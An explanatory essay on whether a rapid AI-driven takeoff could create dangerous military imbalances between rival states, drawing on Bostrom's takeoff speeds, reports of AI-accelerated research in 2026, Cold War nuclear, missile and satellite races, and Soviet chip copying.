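# Would a rapid technological takeoff create dangerous military imbalances between rival states?

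## What is a rapid takeoff, and when is a military imbalance dangerous?

A rapid takeoff is a period in which technological capability, industrial production or both double in months or a few years instead of decades. The world economy has never grown at that pace. The idea comes from research on artificial intelligence (AI), where people ask what would happen if machines took over the work of scientists and factory workers. One result might be a military imbalance. A lead of a year or two usually gives a state somewhat better weapons, or gives it those weapons somewhat sooner. During a rapid takeoff, the same lead might make its forces far stronger than its rival's.

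The statistician I. J. Good described in 1965 how a rapid takeoff could happen. He argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on until machines far surpassed people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the terms for discussing the strategic consequences in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on the history of those terms, traces much of their present influence on American policy to *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the AI company OpenAI, predicted a race between the United States and China. Later that year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks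 at least as well as the most competent people. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China has joined such a race yet.

### Explosions of intelligence and of industry

An intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) emphasizes the point at which AI systems can themselves design and build more capable ones. Rendall and colleagues note that AI might improve not only software but also the chips it runs on and the capacity to manufacture them.

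In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of people. This difference has little effect while AI does little of the world's research. Once AI's contribution rivals the human one, total research effort begins to grow at closer to AI's rate, and they expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They illustrate this pace by compressing the history of 1925 to 2025 into one decade, in which about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than fields that depend on slow or costly experiments.

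An industrial explosion is a period in which physical production grows faster and faster because automated factories build more automated factories. Today a country needs more people to build and staff more factories, so its supply of workers limits how fast production can grow. If robots did all of that work, including making more robots, factories could produce their own workers. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that the physical output of a fully automated economy would double roughly every year.

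Growth in production affects weapons more directly than growth in intelligence, because a better missile design threatens nobody until someone builds the missile, and one missile is much less of a threat than ten thousand. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* cites critics who make a similar point about AI-designed "wonderweapons". They argue that these weapons may require large amounts of power and slow physical testing, and that armed forces must then fit them into what they already have. Cyberweapons are the main exception. An attacker needs only computers to make and use them, so an intelligence explosion could change the balance in cyberspace before any new factories opened.

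### Three speeds of takeoff

Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between the first machine with human-level general intelligence and the first radically superintelligent one. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of his chapter, he thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one.

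He treated the speed of improvement as the effort applied to a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. Effort should rise when human-level AI attracts money and talent, and again after what he called the crossover, when the system starts doing most of the work of improving itself. He thought difficulty would probably hold steady or fall.

According to the notes to the same summary, a project may not reach the crossover that easily, since many tools help their makers without setting off runaway improvement. Suppose Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours on searches. The company would save 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvement would arrive hardly any sooner. A system has to supply a large part of what goes into its own improvement before each improvement speeds up the next one much.

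Another reason to doubt the fastest scenario is that many who discussed it in the early 2010s imagined AI as a hand-written program that could revise itself quickly, whereas today's language models need long training runs. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* therefore extrapolates to a transition lasting months to years, with several projects taking off at once. This is Bostrom's moderate takeoff, and the closest match to a rapid takeoff in the sense of the economy doubling within months or a few years. The match is loose because Bostrom was estimating the time between two levels of machine intelligence and had no particular rate of economic growth in mind.

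### Lead time and capability gap

A state's lead over a rival can mean two things. Lead time is how long, in months or years, the rival will take to reach the state's current capability. The capability gap is the ratio between the two states' capabilities at a given moment.

When technology advances faster, the same lead time produces a larger gap in capability between rival states. Suppose two states follow the same path of growth, one a year ahead of the other. If capability doubles every ten years, the leader is only about 7 percent ahead, but if it doubles every year, the leader is twice as capable as its rival.

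Bostrom concluded that a faster takeoff widens the gap between projects, as Katja Grace (2014) summarises in *Superintelligence 7*. A project that begins its takeoff shortly after the leader could still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence.

### When an imbalance is dangerous

States are usually unequal in strength, and most unequal neighbours are at peace. Portugal does not arm against Spain, which has more than four times as many people. Stronger states also cannot reliably make weaker ones obey. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, in which the much stronger side failed to install or keep the government it wanted. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have repelled every attempt at contact. The island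 is weaker evidence than the wars, as he partly concedes, because no industrial state has had much to gain there.

The most extreme imbalance is what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other strengths sufficient for an actor "to achieve complete world domination". What counts as decisive depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not suffice now, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a more practical test, whether an actor could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and might plausibly do so. By this test, a plague that would kill nearly everyone gives no decisive advantage to a democracy that would never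 release it.

Nuclear weapons further raise the threshold for a dangerous imbalance. A state that keeps its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, can make attacking it ruinous even if it is poorer than its rival and worse armed in every other respect.

An imbalance can become dangerous in three ways: the leading state coerces or attacks its rival, the state falling behind attacks first, or the two states race and misjudge each other.

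A leading state may be able to coerce its rivals by threat alone if it can reveal its advantage without losing it, as a nuclear power can reveal its arsenal. Advantages that depend on secrecy are more destructive because the leader gains nothing from them until it uses them.

A state that is falling behind may start a war now because it expects the balance of power to worsen later. This is called preventive war. A preemptive attack, by contrast, is one that a state launches because it believes the other side is about to strike. Mateusz suggests that if China expected the United States to be close to a decisive advantage, it might in extreme circumstances strike first. A state that is ahead can feel the same temptation when its lead is shrinking. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, senior American officers argued for war on the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear force. President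 Eisenhower rejected the idea because too many people would die.

Misjudgement can make an imbalance dangerous even without an aggressive leader or a desperate rival. Governments can count planes and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that present methods of measuring its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could each conclude from the same balance that they would probably win. One of them might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its computer networks. The political scientist James Fearon expects that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligent attempt to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unjustified fear of such an attack could still make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

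### AI research by AI in late 2026

AI systems now do a large and growing part of the work of AI research, under human direction. OpenAI reported on 18 November 2026 that its agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, succeeded in an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The company warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, and the researchers credited people with most of the central ideas behind its recent models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that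 Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, as Luisa Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. METR also judged that AI cannot yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training, as the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV reported in *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. Nobody has yet shown a self-sustaining acceleration, in which each generation of models speeds up the next without more human effort. A single doubling of pace could be the start of one or a one-time gain. The Chinese business site Huxiu surveyed the field up to 21 November in *递归自我改进* ("Recursive self-improvement", 2026) and concluded that AI had not yet completed the full loop of improving itself. The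 UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Technical primer* of 30 November, adds that people still set the research priorities, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

### Five questions in a chain

Whether a rapid takeoff would create a dangerous imbalance between rival states depends on five questions.

1. Is there a lead? New technologies usually spread, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues in a reply that accompanies Grace's summary. He reckons that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. States start much closer to that goal. One with a quarter of the world's output would equal all the others together if it tripled its production while theirs stood still.
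2. Does the lead grow? Faster growth widens the gap that a fixed lead time produces, but spying, trade or a bottleneck in the leader's own industry can shorten the lead itself.
3. Does it become force? The leader has to turn better designs and larger output into weapons that work, and into armed forces that can use them.
4. Does it defeat deterrence? Against a nuclear rival, the leader would have to destroy the rival's means of retaliation, block the retaliation, or be willing to suffer it.
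5. Does it provoke war? A war can begin while deterrence is still sound, if one government comes to believe that it soon will not be.

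## How far apart did rivals reach nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites, and what did the leads bring?

For more than forty years the United States and the Soviet Union competed to develop weapons that each thought might decide a war, and historians can date most of their first successes to the day. The table covers five technology thresholds, meaning capabilities that a state either has or lacks. The numbers in brackets show how many years Britain, France and China trailed the first country to cross each threshold.

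| Threshold | United States | Soviet Union | Lead time between the two | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb test | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 49 months | 3 October 1952 (7.2) | 13 February 1960 (14.6) | 16 October 1964 (19.3) |
| Two-stage thermonuclear test | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 | 37 months | 8 November 1957 (5.0) | 24 August 1968 (15.8) | 17 June 1967 (14.6) |
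| Missile flight over intercontinental range | 28 November 1958 | 21 August 1957 | 15 months | relied on submarine missiles | relied on submarine missiles | 18 May 1980 (22.7) |
| Satellite launched on its own rocket | 31 January 1958 | 4 October 1957 | 4 months | 28 October 1971 (14.1) | 26 November 1965 (8.1) | 24 April 1970 (12.6) |
| Launch of first working reconnaissance satellite | 18 August 1960 | 26 April 1962 | 20 months | none in the Cold War | 7 July 1995 (34.9) | 26 November 1975 (15.3) |

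Bostrom made a similar comparison of six technologies in the chapter *A Decisive Strategic Advantage?*. He put the gap between the superpowers at about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and 60 for missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads (MIRVs). He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. The median is 20 months for both his six gaps and the five in the table.

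The two lists disagree about ICBMs. Bostrom puts the United States four months ahead, which fits the dates when the missiles entered service: September 1959 for the American Atlas and January 1960 for the Soviet R-7. Measured by first flight, the Soviet Union was 15 months ahead. The gap in human spaceflight depends just as much on which milestone is used. Alan Shepard flew one month after Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, but Shepard's flight lasted only 15 minutes and did not reach orbit. John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth ten months after Gagarin. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, nine months after the first American fusion test, but its designers could not scale it up much further. They did not test a two-stage bomb, in which a fission explosion compresses and ignites a separate charge of fusion fuel, until 1955.

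None of these choices changes the larger pattern. The superpowers followed each other within about four years, while Britain, France and China took much longer. Their median lag is 14.6 years, almost nine times the median between the superpowers.

### Why the Soviet Union caught up so quickly

Soviet physicists started with much of the same science as the Americans. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and published the result within weeks, and laboratories in several countries soon repeated the experiment. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. In 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government released the Smyth Report, a general account of how it had made the bombs, and a Russian translation soon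 followed.

Spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs, gave the Soviet Union details that the published science left out. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team there, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before its first test. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, passed on information independently. Lavrentiy Beria, the former secret police chief who ran the Soviet project, used such reports to check his own scientists' work. The bomb they tested in 1949 was a close copy of the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki.

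Spying probably cut the American monopoly from six or seven years to four, though the exact time saved is uncertain. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies. The Soviet record supports an estimate of about that size, because in September 1951 the same scientists tested a bomb of their own design, much lighter and more powerful than their copy of the American one. Spying helped less with the hydrogen bomb, because the early American ideas that Fuchs passed on did not work. Soviet physicists appear to have found the two-stage design largely by themselves in 1954, and they tested it three years after the Americans did.

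A shortage of materials slowed the Soviet bomb project more than a lack of ideas did. In 1945 Soviet search teams found roughly 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, later estimated that the find had saved him a year. German specialists also helped to produce pure uranium metal. In rocketry, both superpowers began with German expertise. The United States took in Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the V-2 missile, and more than a hundred of his colleagues. The Soviet Union took a less senior group and had its own engineers build a copy of the V-2, which flew in 1948. The missile race was close partly because both sides started from the V-2.

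The Soviet Union also learned from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. Bostrom notes that such a demonstration can encourage others to develop an invention independently, as can fear of falling behind. Before August 1945 the Soviet project was a small laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put it under a special committee with first claim on labour and materials. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. In 1950 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that the Soviet project employed 330,000 to 460,000, a large share of them in mining.

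Britain's experience suggests that this effort mattered more than secrets. British scientists, including William Penney, who later led the British bomb project, had worked at Los Alamos, and they kept what they had learned when Congress ended the partnership by law in 1946. But Britain was short of money and decided to build a bomb only in January 1947. It tested its first one three years after the Soviet Union, which had stolen information that was not as good but had unlimited funding.

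American officials disagreed widely about how long their nuclear lead would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, warned that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought it might take the Soviet Union up to twenty years. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date of the first Soviet test, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

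### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For those four years only one state had nuclear weapons. If a short lead in a decisive technology lets the leader dominate the world, the effect should appear in this period. The US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official count of the arsenal, with data up to April 1994. A kiloton is the explosive power of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is that of a million tons.

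| Year | Warheads, official count | Total yield (megatons) | Average yield (kilotons) | Warheads, NRDC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 20 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 20 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 20 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 25 | 235 |

The estimates in the last column come from the Natural Resources Defense Council's (NRDC) *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives the same figures for these years. These estimates differ from the other count by more than a factor of two in 1947 and 1948, perhaps because the two counts use different definitions of a complete weapon. On either count, the United States had fewer than 35 bombs two years into its monopoly.

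Each bomb in the 1949 arsenal was about as powerful as those of 1945. The Department of Energy's *Proposed Declassification of the Yields of Retired Nuclear Weapons* (2000) puts the Hiroshima bomb at 15 kilotons and the Nagasaki bomb at 21. In 1954 the United States tested a 15-megaton bomb, which *Nuclear weapons of the United States* lists as the country's largest. It was more than three times as powerful as the entire 1949 arsenal.

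At short notice, the United States could have used even fewer bombs than these counts suggest. When the new Atomic Energy Commission took over the stockpile in early 1947, it found parts for perhaps seven bombs, none of them assembled. The historian David Alan Rosenberg described the practical difficulties in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983). A bomb weighed about 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble it. It was too large to fit under the aircraft on the ground, so the crew lowered it into a pit, rolled the bomber over it and hoisted it up. Through 1948 the air force had only about 30 bombers modified for the job, all in one group in New Mexico.

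These bombers, B-29s, could not reach most Soviet targets from the United States and return, so they needed bases in Britain, the Middle East or Japan. Their crews would also have had to find cities using poor maps, some based on captured German photographs. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, who had just taken command of the bomber force, ordered a practice raid on Dayton, Ohio. By his account, not one aircraft completed the mission as planned.

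An American war plan of December 1948 called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities, when the official count of the arsenal was 50. In May 1949 a committee of officers led by the air force general Hubert Harmon estimated that such an attack, if carried out as planned, would kill 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The officers did not expect this to make the Soviet government surrender or to stop its army from advancing into western Europe. But they still thought the bomb would be the only means of doing rapid and serious damage at the start of a war.

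The Second World War explains the committee's doubt that the Soviet Union would surrender. Between 1941 and 1945 the country had lost some 27 million people, ten times as many as the committee expected the bombs to kill, and it had won even after losing much of its industrial territory to the German army.

### What the monopoly gained

American leaders hoped at first that the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, went to a conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 expecting this. The Soviet minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about Byrnes having the bomb in his pocket and conceded nothing, and the conference ended without agreement. Stalin seems to have concluded that giving way to the threat of the bomb would only invite more pressure.

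Over the next four years, the American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of eastern Europe, backing a communist seizure of power in Czechoslovakia or blockading West Berlin. President Truman later claimed that he had forced Soviet troops out of northern Iran in 1946 with an ultimatum, but historians have found no record that he sent one.

The Berlin blockade is the clearest case of a nuclear signal. In July 1948 Truman sent 60 B-29s to Britain, and officials let newspapers describe them as atomic bombers, though none had been modified to carry atomic bombs. Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949, after Western air forces had shown that they could supply the city through a winter. The bomb may have helped to keep Soviet fighters from shooting at the supply planes, but Stalin had other reasons for restraint, since shooting would have risked a war with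 the United States, nuclear or not.

The bomb may also have deterred Stalin from actions he never tried, though no one can count these. The most plausible example is an invasion of western Europe. The United States would hardly have cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.5 million in 1947 if the bomb had not offset the larger Soviet army. It is much less clear whether Stalin ever wanted to invade.

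Washington also offered to give up its monopoly on certain conditions. Under the Baruch plan of 1946, an international agency would have controlled uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their veto over punishment for violations. Bostrom argues that Stalin refused because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily be outvoted. Stalin also had reason to refuse because the plan would have stopped his programme while the Americans kept their knowledge of how to build a bomb, and kept their existing bombs until the controls were working.

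### Proposals for preventive war

Some Americans and Britons wanted to use the US nuclear monopoly before it ended. Bostrom names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann among prominent intellectuals who favoured launching or threatening a first strike. Russell mainly wanted to threaten war to make the Soviet Union agree to international control of atomic energy, though he accepted that the threat might have to be carried out. Von Neumann thought that war was coming anyway and that waiting would make it worse.

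Officials made similar arguments. In 1946 Groves wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace. The following month General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered to. The air force suspended him. Truman had already rejected preventive war in a broadcast, calling it a weapon of dictators.

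These men were less isolated than the public rebukes suggest. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), found that much of the American government worried between 1949 and 1954 that its window of advantage was closing. Few leaders feel pressed to use a lead they expect to keep for twenty years, and the temptation grew stronger after the monopoly ended because a Soviet attack on American cities only then became a near prospect.

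The reasons for refusing were partly moral. NSC 68, a secret review of American strategy from April 1950, said that most Americans would find an unprovoked attack unacceptable. It also made a military argument close to the Harmon committee's. The United States could strike a powerful atomic blow but had little else to attack with. The Soviet government would probably survive and could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. In effect, this threat to western Europe protected the Soviet Union even before it had an atomic bomb.

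By January 1955, when the Eisenhower administration formally ruled out preventive war, the American arsenal had grown far larger and the military objection to a first strike had weakened. But the Soviet Union now had nuclear bombs and aircraft that could carry them at least as far as America's allies.

### Was four years nearly enough?

Bostrom suggests that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in these years, or been in a position to gain one. The evidence better supports the second possibility. In 1947 the United States had 13 bombs, too few to destroy Soviet power, and in 1949 its own officers doubted that ten times as many would be enough. But it could have built more bombs sooner and tried to destroy Soviet nuclear plants as they appeared. The government would have had to adopt this policy in 1945 and keep to it through several elections. It would also have needed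 to know where the plants were, and American intelligence knew little about that.

Above all, the United States lacked production capacity. Its official stockpile grew thirteenfold between 1947 and 1949, doubling about every six and a half months. This is one of the few times a major military capability has grown at the pace of a rapid takeoff, and it started from almost nothing. Most of the build-up came later. By 1953 the United States had 1,169 warheads with 17 times the total yield of 1949, while later Western estimates give the Soviet Union about 120 warheads. The American arsenal peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

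If the Soviet Union had not tested its first bomb until mid-1953, as the CIA had thought most likely, the US monopoly would have lasted eight years. By then the United States would have had about a thousand fission bombs and the means to make hydrogen bombs. An attack with that arsenal could have wrecked the Soviet Union as an industrial state. The actual four-year monopoly was too short to give the United States that capability, largely because it spent those years learning to manufacture the weapon. A state that could go from first test to mass production in a few months would gain much more from a four-year lead.

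Bostrom grants that conquest by nuclear war would have done almost unthinkable harm even during the American nuclear monopoly. He expects the temptation to be stronger if a state can disarm its rivals without killing anybody. He adds that states usually avoid large gambles, and will not risk all their territory for a ten percent chance of a tenfold gain. The monopoly shows how a democracy behaved when conquest would have been destructive and uncertain, so it is weaker evidence of what a government would do if it could disarm its rivals reliably and with little harm.

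### Sputnik and the value of being first

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957. The United States followed with Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958, 119 days later. In the meantime, the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik 2, which carried a dog, and an American rocket had exploded on the launch pad in December in front of television cameras.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 119 days before the United States launched Explorer 1, and its satellites were much heavier. Sputnik weighed 84 kilograms and Explorer 1 weighed 14. Sputnik 2, launched in November, weighed 508, about 36 times as much as Explorer 1. Soviet engineers had built the R-7 rocket to carry a heavy early hydrogen bomb to the United States, and it could lift far more than the modified short-range missile that launched Explorer 1. The Soviet advantage in lifting power came partly from being behind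 in bomb design, since American designers expected lighter warheads and so needed less powerful rockets.

The United States could probably have launched the first satellite. In September 1956 von Braun's team flew a rocket that might have put a small satellite into orbit if its last stage had been live. The Eisenhower administration had preferred a separate rocket with a more scientific image, and saw no need to hurry. It was also preparing reconnaissance satellites and worried that other countries would object to having them overhead. Four days after Sputnik's launch, the deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, told Eisenhower that the Russians had unintentionally done the United States a good turn. Sputnik had flown over other countries, and no government had protested.

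Sputnik had large political effects, though it had no military use. Within a year the United States founded its space agency, NASA, and a defence research agency, ARPA, and Congress voted about a billion dollars for education in science and languages. The launch also persuaded many people that the Soviet Union could soon attack American cities with missiles, and that the United States would have no way to respond.

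### The missile gap

This fear became known as the missile gap. In November 1957 a committee led by Rowan Gaither, a former chairman of the RAND Corporation, warned Eisenhower that Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground by 1959. It recommended about $44 billion in extra spending on missiles and shelters over five years. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 operational ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. By the NRDC's count, the United States had six ICBMs in 1959.

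The estimates measured what Soviet factories could build if ordered to, but the government did not order that many R-7s. The missile burned liquid oxygen, which boils away and could not stay in the tanks, and crews needed many hours to prepare it for launch. It also needed an enormous pad served by a railway. The government built only a handful of pads and waited for a better missile, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories turned out rockets like sausages. In 1961 the Soviet Union probably had between four and six missiles ready to fire at the United States.

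The Soviet Union flew the first ICBM 15 months before the United States flew its own, but it ended up with fewer of them because its design was too clumsy to deploy in quantity. American engineers, who came later, concentrated on missiles that were easier to build and hide.

Eisenhower doubted the missile gap because he had photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956. The flights had found no large missile bases, but they had covered only part of the country, so supporters of the high estimates could reply that the missiles were somewhere else. The flights stopped in May 1960, when a Soviet missile shot down a U-2. Eisenhower could not publish the findings without admitting to years of illegal overflights, and John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in that year's presidential election.

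Satellite photographs settled the question. Under a secret programme called Corona, the CIA and the air force put cameras into orbit and had the film dropped back by parachute for an aircraft to catch near Hawaii. After a dozen failed attempts, a mission launched on 18 August 1960 returned usable pictures, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. They did not show details smaller than about ten metres, but R-7 bases were large and lay on railways, so analysts knew where to look and could recognise one.

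In June 1961 American intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers. By September, after several more successful reconnaissance satellite missions, they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. In October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States could strike back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. He cited America's some 600 heavy bombers, 96 missiles on submarines and dozens of ICBMs.

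By then the belief had shaped policy. In early 1961 Kennedy sped up the construction of missile submarines and doubled the capacity to produce the Minuteman, a new ICBM. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February that he saw no gap, but the White House had disowned the remark. The administration settled on a force of 1,000 Minutemen years after satellite images had led to a corrected count. The false estimate lasted about four years and left the United States with missiles that it kept for decades. In a 1967 speech McNamara conceded that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

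Gilpatric's speech also showed Khrushchev that the Americans knew how weak he was. The following year he sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, from which they could reach much of the United States. Historians still argue over his motives, which included defending Cuba, but many think he also wanted a quick way to offset America's lead in missiles. The better information that calmed the United States may therefore have made the Soviet Union more reckless.

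In the longer run, reconnaissance satellites helped both superpowers. The Soviet Union had its own by 1962, and when the two countries first agreed to limit their missiles, in 1972, each could count the other's missiles from orbit and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) likens the present AI race between the United States and China to the nuclear race of the late 1950s and early 1960s, and uses the parallel to argue for arms control. The parallel is weakest on verification, because AI is much harder to count than missiles.

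The longest gap Bostrom gives is the five years between American and Soviet MIRVs. From 1970 the United States could put several warheads on one missile, multiplying its force without building more launchers. When the Soviet Union followed in 1975, its larger missiles could each carry more warheads. American planners then spent years worrying that Soviet warheads could destroy American Minuteman missiles in their silos. Henry Kissinger, who had been national security adviser when the first American MIRVs went into service, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

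### How far a few races can support a rule

The six cases are poor evidence that a serious rival always catches up within about five years. Bostrom chose races that both superpowers had considered important, and both finished all six, so the list leaves out rivals that gave up.

Some of the missing cases are well known. Germany began work on nuclear fission before the United States did but never built a bomb. The Soviet Union tried to land people on the Moon but gave up after its rocket failed in all four launches between 1969 and 1972. More than half a century later, Russia still has not landed anyone there. The lag in human spaceflight is therefore one month if the threshold is reaching space, but it has not ended if the threshold is landing people on the Moon. The United States put its first stealth aircraft into service in 1983, and China followed in 2017.

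Bostrom gives much longer lags from earlier history. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, and Europeans needed about a thousand to learn how to make porcelain. He is surely right that knowledge now spreads faster, but a follower can also fall too far behind to learn from the leader. When Grace hosted a discussion of his chapter, one reader cited as an example the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, which had no time to copy Spanish weapons before they fell. Others replied that disease and local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success.

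Secret leads are missing for a different reason, since a race that only one side knows about seldom gets into a table. Britain read German military messages for most of the Second World War, and Germany never caught up because it never learned that it was behind. Bostrom cites public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. British government cryptographers worked out its main ideas in the early 1970s, and academics published them in 1976 and 1978 without knowing of the earlier work.

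The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the five races in the first table were not independent. The same Soviet rocket, with different upper stages, served as the first ICBM and launched both Sputnik and the first Soviet reconnaissance satellites, and a thermonuclear bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off. It would be fairer to count two races than five. If a superpower had only a 55 percent chance of matching its rival within about five years in each race, five successes out of five independent races would still happen one time in twenty. With two races, the same would be true if the chance were as low as 22 percent.

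Despite these objections, a narrower rule holds for the years between 1945 and 1975. A state with first-rate scientists and a very large economy usually caught up in under five years if it knew what its rival had done and gave the effort the highest priority. States with fewer resources took between five and thirty-five years. Even for a superpower, the rule covers only the first working example of a weapon, and the missile race shows that the timing of the first example can be a poor guide to which state will have more of them.

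## Did rivals also catch up in chips, and how large is the lead now?

A state that has built an atomic bomb keeps that ability, and its bombs remain useful even if American ones improve. The best computer chip, by contrast, is ordinary a few years later, so a country that copies it must start again on its successor. Quantity also matters more for chips. Two bombs helped end the war with Japan, but a leading AI company needs hundreds of thousands of chips.

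The number of usable chips a factory makes depends on its yield, the share of chips that work. Manufacturers print many copies of a circuit on a silicon disc called a wafer, and one speck of dust can ruin a copy. In the simplest model, yield = e^(−D × A), where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. Large AI chips cover about 8 square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45 percent of them work, and with 0.5, fewer than 2 percent do. A factory with the lower defect rate would therefore get about 25 times as many working chips from each wafer as one with the higher rate, even if both used the same design. Real factories narrow the difference by switching off the faulty parts of a chip and selling it with the remaining parts working.

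### The Soviet attempt to follow

Within months of each other, two American companies invented the integrated circuit, which puts several electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments showed his colleagues a working circuit on 12 September 1958. He had made it from germanium and joined the parts by hand with fine gold wires. In January 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor wrote down a more practical design, in which metal lines printed on the silicon connected the parts. Fairchild had a working version in 1960.

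Soviet engineers were close behind at first. Yuri Osokin, who worked in Riga, built a simple germanium circuit in 1962, and that year the government made Zelenograd, a new town outside Moscow, its centre for microelectronics. But the gap soon widened. Intel began selling its 8080 processor in 1974, and a Soviet copy was in use by 1979. Intel's next major processor, the 8086, came out in 1978, and the Soviet copy followed in about 1985. The delay was similar for whole computers. IBM delivered its first System/360 machines in 1965, and the Soviet bloc's version appeared in 1972.

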